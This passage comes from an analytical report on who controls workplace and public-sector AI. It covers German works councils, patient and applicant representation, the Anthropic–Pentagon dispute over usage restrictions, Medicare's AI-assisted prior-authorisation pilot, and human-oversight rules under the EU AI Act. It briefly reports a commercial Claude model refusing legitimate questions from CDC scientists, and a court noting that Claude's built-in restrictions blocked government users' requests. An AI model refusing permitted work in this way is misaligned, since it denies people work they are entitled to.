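The value of such a safeguard depends on its wording. A clause that promises a joint committee gives nurses a place to object. If it also states that the nurse's assessment prevails until a second nurse has reviewed the patient, it changes who has authority on the ward that night. This stronger clause is harder to win because it costs the hospital more, since it may have to call in extra staff.

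Bargaining also leaves out most American workers, because only about one in ten belongs to a union. Even where there is a union, an employer can often decide alone to adopt a technology and negotiate only over its effects on staff.

### How German co-determination works

German workers have stronger rights that don't depend on a strike. They can elect a works council, which represents them at their workplace and is legally separate from any union. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer only has to inform and consult the council about most plans. On some subjects the council has co-determination, which means the employer needs either its agreement or an arbitration award before acting.

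Suppose that a private German company runs the hospital with the clot tool, and that the software records how often each radiologist rejects a flag. The procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The hospital informs the council of its plans, gives it the necessary documents and discusses the likely effects on staff. Section 90 of the Act explicitly mentions AI, and requires this early enough for the council's objections to influence the plans.
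2. The council can call in an outside expert. It normally has to show that it needs one, but section 80(3) treats the need as established when the council has to assess AI.
3. The two sides negotiate over the monitoring. Section 87(1) no. 6 gives the council co-determination over technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. If they agree, they sign a works agreement, which binds the hospital.
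4. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Each side appoints the same number of members, and both accept an independent chair. If they can't settle on one, the labour court appoints the chair.
5. Either side then has two weeks to challenge the decision in the labour court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

The chair matters most in the fourth step. The chair doesn't take part in the first vote, so with three members on each side, the result may well be a tie. After more discussion, the committee votes again with the chair, who can break the tie. A works council can therefore delay the hospital and force it to justify the monitoring to an outsider, but it can't block the system forever. The hospital also pays for the committee, which gives it a reason to settle earlier.

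The council's right is broader than the wording of section 87 suggests. Courts have long held that it covers any device suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, as Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer* explains. Nearly all workplace software keeps some record of who did what. Even if the hospital sincerely promised never to look at individual radiologists' rejections, it would still need the council's agreement.

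Bitkom's *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from Germany's digital industry association, points out that an employer can't refuse a works council an expert by arguing that the council or the company's own staff already know enough about AI. But the right has limits, because the two sides still have to agree on who the expert is, how much work they will do and what it will cost. If the employer refuses, the council has to ask a labour court to overrule it, which takes time. The right still matters, because a council of nurses and porters can't negotiate well over software that only the hospital's engineers understand.

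Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) notes that if an employer skips the procedure, a works council can ask a court to stop the launch of an AI monitoring tool, or to suspend one already in use, until the procedure is complete. A court may also decide that employees did not have to follow instructions based on the tool.

Employers complain mostly about delay. *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025), by the law firm GÖRG, reports that negotiations over software typically take months. Another law firm, Luther, accuses some works councils of obstructing software just to exercise their rights. Law firms that advise employers hear about the worst cases, so these complaints don't show how common obstruction is. A works council can also gain concessions on an unrelated matter by holding up software the employer urgently needs.

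The best evidence on whether worker power discourages investment concerns company boards. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares German companies founded shortly before and after a reform in August 1994 that ended the requirement for new stock corporations to give a third of their board seats to workers' representatives. The companies that kept those representatives invested at least as much as the others and paid similar wages, which counts against the fear that giving workers a say drives away capital. The result may not carry over to works councils, because they can hold up a particular system, while representatives with a third of the board seats are a minority. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from the German trade union confederation DGB, calls for new co-determination rules but acknowledges that reliable studies of AI's effects on workplaces are scarce.

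### Where the council's power runs out

The works council of a medical technology manufacturer sought an injunction to stop staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools. As Fingerle and Schubert (2024) describe, the company had allowed employees to use the tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had published guidelines on its intranet. The Hamburg Labour Court refused the injunction in January 2024. The employer couldn't see what staff typed into their own accounts, so it couldn't monitor them, and the council therefore had no right of co-determination.

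The ruling makes sense under a law about surveillance, but it shows how little that law has to do with whether a use of AI is good. If the company had bought a secure version and kept records of its use, it would probably have needed the council's agreement. By leaving staff to use their own accounts, it avoided that negotiation but lost the ability to check what they did with confidential information. A tool that gave nurses dangerous advice but recorded nothing about them would also fall outside section 87(1) no. 6, although the employer would still have to consult the council.

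A second ruling, in December 2024, narrowed what councils can insist on. The Hesse Regional Labour Court held that data protection is not part of this co-determination right, so an employer doesn't have to negotiate over matters such as how long it keeps personal data. Data-protection law still applies, but the council can't use arbitration to get stricter terms. Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* cautions that other regional courts may not follow the decision.

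Some workers can't elect a council of their own. *Germany*, by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, describes a food delivery company that had managers and office staff in some cities and only couriers, directed by an app, in others. Couriers in several of the cities without managers had elected councils, but in January 2026 the Federal Labour Court ruled against them. According to Littler's *German Works Councils and Digital Platform Work*, the ruling allows elections only where there is an established level of management. Unions objected that an app which assigns work, monitors couriers and penalises them is doing a manager's job. Their objection is strong because the ruling makes local representation hardest to obtain where software has replaced local managers.

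Many German hospitals also fall outside the Act. It doesn't apply to churches and their charitable institutions, which run many hospitals, or to public bodies, which have staff councils under separate laws. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, notes that the federal law for public employees contains no specific rules on AI, and that some observers want parliament to add them. So radiologists who use the same clot tool can have different rights depending on who owns their hospital.

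Austria goes further than Germany on the most intrusive systems. Eurofound's *Austria* (2023) says that an employer needs the works council's consent for control systems that affect human dignity, and that using one without a works agreement is unlawful. No committee can replace the council's consent, so the council has a true veto. But an older article, Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*, found that Austrian councils were not making full use of their rights over employee data, often because they lacked expertise. The veto does little for workers if their representatives don't recognise when they can use it.

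### When people join too late

Many critics of participation say it comes too late. By the time a hospital asks its nurses about the clot tool, the supplier has chosen what the tool predicts and whose readings count as correct, and the hospital has often signed the contract. The nurses can then influence only minor details, such as the colour of the alert. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fair without giving them any power over it.

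German law shares some of this weakness. Noerr describes co-determination over monitoring as a defensive right. If an employer decides to record working time electronically, for example, the council has a say in the form the recording takes. Because the council responds to the employer's plans, it has much less influence over which problems the employer tries to solve with software.

Defenders of late participation can reply that many important choices are still open after the purchase. The hospital has to decide where to set the threshold, which alerts reach a phone at night, what the software records about staff and who can switch it off. Staff can also judge these choices better once they have seen the tool working. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma that a new technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects, and has become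 expensive to change by the time they are clear.

A trial can ease the dilemma if people have the power to end it. Bitkom suggests that when negotiations are difficult, the works council could temporarily tolerate an AI system in return for monitoring of the tool and the right to audit it. The two sides would then negotiate over problems they had seen. But staff may come to rely on the system, and managers may treat its removal as unthinkable. It would help to set an end date, after which the hospital must switch the tool off unless the council agrees to keep it. Management, which usually benefits from delay once a system is running, would then have to get the council's agreement.

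Finding out about a system late also matters less to people who can stop it than to those who can only comment on it. For example, a German works council can still ask a court to suspend the software, whereas a patient panel can only object in writing.

### Who speaks for patients and applicants

Works councils and unions represent an organisation's employees, but hospital patients don't elect anyone and usually depend on the hospital to invite a few of them onto a committee. Those who accept tend to have time, confidence and some interest in how hospitals work, so they may be quite different from other patients. They can also become reluctant to criticise a hospital that chose them and could replace them.

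Public bodies give patients' representatives different amounts of power. On Germany's Federal Joint Committee, which decides what the public health insurers cover, the representatives can speak and propose motions but can't vote. In England, NICE recommends which treatments the health service should fund, and its committees include lay members who have the same say in decisions as the doctors and economists. A hospital could use the English arrangement to choose the clot tool's threshold. A dozen specialists could easily outvote one lay member, so the hospital would need several, and would have to explain the test results to them beforehand.

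Patients' interests can conflict with those of the staff. The record of how often each radiologist rejects a correct flag could help the hospital find a doctor who misses clots. That would help patients, but radiologists have good reason to fear that a manager will use the same record to discipline someone for careful disagreement. In Germany the works council could insist on pooled figures that name no one. If the dispute went to arbitration, the Act would require the conciliation committee to consider the interests of the establishment and its employees. It doesn't mention patients there, so their safety would count only if the hospital raised it.

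A sensible compromise would keep the names hidden from managers but let a small group of clinicians see them when a radiologist's record is far worse than chance could explain. Patients could reasonably ask for more after a death. Someone should argue the patients' case before the two sides sign any agreement, because both might prefer pooled figures. Staff might want to protect themselves, and the hospital might worry that detailed records could help a patient who sues.

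A works council also has some power over how an employer chooses among job applicants. Under section 95 of the German Act, guidelines for selecting recruits need the council's approval, and Bitkom notes that this still applies when AI helps to draw them up. Bitkom expects councils to ask about the data behind such systems because of the risk of bias. The council can therefore question the software before it rejects any applicants. But current employees elect the council, and they may care more about their own chances of promotion. The council can also require the employer to advertise vacancies internally first, which favours them over outsiders.

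Applicants' own rights mostly apply after the system is in place. EU data-protection law generally lets people refuse decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. Bitkom explains that a decision stops counting as purely automated when a person checks that particular result and makes their own decision based on it. A recruiter who approves a list of 500 rejections in a minute has hardly done that, but an applicant would struggle to prove how long the recruiter spent.

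## Limits set from outside by suppliers, insurers and the law

Even if a hospital's managers, staff and patients all agreed on how to use an AI system, outsiders could stop them. The supplier's contract may forbid the use, an insurer may refuse to pay for the treatment that follows, or the law may require a human check they had not planned.

### How a supplier limits its customers

The supplier of a general-purpose language model can write limits into the contract or train them into the model. Anthropic does both with Claude, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The company trains the commercial version to follow human values, monitors it with software that can sometimes intervene when it detects harmful activity, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy.

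Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security agencies, has looser limits. Its monitoring software records risk scores but can't interrupt anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic has to trust the defence department to follow the usage policy, because it can't read the department's prompts or enforce the policy by technical means.

A customer can break a promise to its supplier more easily than it can get round a model's refusal. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, presumably because of limits meant for the general public. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but until then the agency's scientists could not get Claude to answer questions they had every right to ask. A hospital toxicologist would be in the same position if the hospital's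 chatbot refused to discuss lethal doses.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude on a new platform. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

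Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. He called their concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

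Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026) stressed in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company supported military work and that the department already used Claude for tasks such as intelligence analysis. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

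The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), chief executive Amodei pointed out that it covered only customers' use of Claude in their contracts with the department.

### Who should decide which military uses are acceptable

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said the company restricted use in fully autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough, and use for mass surveillance of Americans because it would violate their fundamental rights. Amodei had also told the department by email that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

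The first reason is technical. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it probably knows more than a general does about how the model fails. The second is a value judgement. Engineers have no special authority on such judgements, but a company can decline to sell its product for a purpose it thinks wrong.

Hegseth answered that the fate of the armed forces belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, complained that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. On that account, a company executive would have had the power to decide on an exception during a military operation. The judge in California, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in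 operations beyond the usage limits.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute sides with the government. It argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

This is a good argument against letting a supplier choose which operations go ahead, and Amodei accepted it. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and offered to help it move to another supplier. It is a weaker defence of "all lawful uses". If the law lags behind the technology, lawfulness is a loose limit, and the department's own lawyers would usually be the first to interpret it. Congress could write the two restrictions into law or reject them. Either way, elected representatives would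 have made the decision, and the department would no longer depend on a supplier's moral judgement.

### Two court rulings under two laws

The department had relied on two different laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in two courts. The results conflict less than they seem to.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
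| What counts as a supply chain risk | An adversary might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person might manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | None once the department has installed a version, and the department tests each version first | It shapes each new version through training, and the department can't keep using old ones |
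| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." The government also admitted in her court that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company.

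The government's lawyer made the same argument to the appeals judges in May and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The court accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law it was applying "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the judges noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They left it to the president and the Secretary of War to balance the risks.

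Much of the disagreement about risk depends on whether a buyer can detect, by testing, what a supplier has trained into a model. If it can, the department could reject a version that refuses too much. If it can't, the department has reason to worry about every model supplier, and singling out Anthropic makes little sense unless its openness about its limits is evidence that it is more likely to hide others. That inference seems backwards, because a company planning to sabotage its customer would probably not argue about the contract first.

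Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The label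 under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

Neither ruling gives Anthropic a say in how the department uses AI. Lin stressed that the department is free to choose another supplier, so the case is about what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms. According to Lin's order, Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Few customers can threaten a supplier with losses that large. An ordinary hospital, for example, has to accept the supplier's usage policy or look for a different model.

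### What an insurer will pay for

Few patients can pay for a spinal implant themselves, so an insurer's refusal to pay often prevents the treatment, even though the insurer doesn't tell doctors what treatment to give. Many US insurers require prior authorisation, which means they will pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first. Traditional Medicare, the part of Medicare that the government runs directly, has seldom required this.

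In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In the pilot, technology companies use AI to help review requests for a short list of services, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

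A doctor can ask for approval in advance, or carry out the procedure and have the technology company review the claim before Medicare pays. Software can speed up an approval, but only a licensed clinician can issue a refusal. The clinician works for the company and doesn't examine the patient.

After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit with more evidence as often as she likes, or ask to discuss the case with a clinician at the company. She can also treat the patient without approval. If Medicare rejects the claim, she can use the usual appeals, but someone has to bear the cost in the meantime. The company therefore has much of the real authority over whether treatment happens, even though the doctor keeps the formal authority to treat.

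The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request. CMS defends the pilot by saying that it doesn't change what Medicare covers, that clinicians make the refusals, and that the companies' pay also depends on the quality of their reviews. The agency chose services with a history of waste or fraud. The case for checking is strong for skin substitutes at least, because Medicare's spending on them rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, which is very hard to explain by patients' needs.

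Paying reviewers out of the savings is harder to defend. Suppose a company keeps 15 per cent of the $20,000 that Medicare saves when the company refuses an implant. It earns $3,000, but only if it refuses. CMS could audit the refusals, take back the fee for each wrong one and add a fine. If a patient has a one-in-ten chance of qualifying, the fine would have to be $27,000 to stop the company from profiting, on average, by refusing. That assumes the audits catch every wrong refusal; if they caught only one in ten, the fine would have to be $297,000. A fixed fee for each review would remove this incentive, but would also give the company less reason to look hard for waste.

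The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031. Refusal rates from its first year can't show whether it works, because a company that refuses three requests in ten may be preventing useless operations or blocking necessary ones, and some doctors may stop submitting requests. To find out, CMS would need independent specialists to check samples of both refusals and approvals, and to follow the health of patients who went without treatment.

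### Laws that reserve refusals for clinicians

Several US states have passed laws to stop private insurers from letting software refuse care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to decide whether care is medically necessary, and an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on that basis. Texas has barred automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each such refusal.

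Texas and Arizona are also in the Medicare pilot, but state insurance laws don't govern traditional Medicare, so patients in the pilot depend on CMS's own rules. These laws also generally don't apply to employers that pay for their workers' health care directly instead of buying insurance, as many large American companies do.

The wording of such a law matters. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster. A law that requires only a doctor's signature would have allowed those rejections. Arizona's law is better because it requires a personal review, but a regulator would have to inspect the insurer's records to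 enforce it, since patients see only the rejection letter.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act goes further than requiring a signature by also specifying what kind of person should oversee a high-risk system. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public health care and setting the price of health insurance. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not settle a dispute like Anthropic's in Europe.

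Article 14 is mainly about suppliers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people should be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is going wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

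A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Article 26, which also contains the duty to inform workers, applies to the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

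Authority is the most demanding of these requirements. A junior doctor may be competent to spot a mistake but afraid to overrule software that the head of department bought. An employee who has to clear 60 cases an hour has the authority to reject any of them but no time to do so. If regulators interpret "support" as including enough time, as they reasonably could, some organisations would have to employ more reviewers or use the system on fewer cases.

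These duties, like the duty to inform workers, will start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and access to benefits, and in August 2028 for AI in medical devices.

### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful.

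Green has two objections. The first is that people can't do what the policies expect, because they are prone to both automation neglect and automation bias. The second is that the policies make doubtful systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the managers who bought the system or the company that built it, much as a doctor can be blamed for a tool that her hospital chose.

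He would therefore put the burden on institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) replies to Green, accepting most of his evidence but not his pessimism about the overseers. It argues that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, enough access to the relevant facts, enough self-control and the right intentions. The radiologists at Urbanside who checked circled spots against the scan had enough power and access to the facts. The laboratory staff in Estonia who trusted every result lacked that access because they had no human result to compare it with, and training could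 not have given them one.

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives. He borrows remedies from democratic government, such as limited terms, group decisions and outside review of the overseers. These would make oversight more reliable, but they are expensive, and a small clinic could hardly afford additional people to review its overseers.

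Another reply is that people in these roles do more than catch mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other purposes, such as treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and making someone answerable for it. A benefits official who listens to a claimant may be worth having even if she never improves the decision. But this supports Green's complaint as much as it answers it, because an organisation that wants her for those reasons should say so and not present her as a safeguard against errors.

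The EU's wording addresses part of Green's first objection, since the policies he criticised often required a human overseer without requiring that person to be able to do the job. It does less to address his second. Neither article requires an organisation to measure how many mistakes its overseers catch, and asking them to "remain aware" of automation bias is a weak remedy, because people who know about a bias can still have it.

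It is often possible to measure how well people catch a tool's errors. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test whether staff are paying attention. A hospital could add old scans with known wrong results to the clot tool's queue, while keeping them out of real patients' records, and count how many a radiologist corrects. That would supply some of the evidence Green wants before anyone relies on her signature. Such a test would be much harder to run for a recruiter or a benefits official, whose cases often have no agreed right answer.
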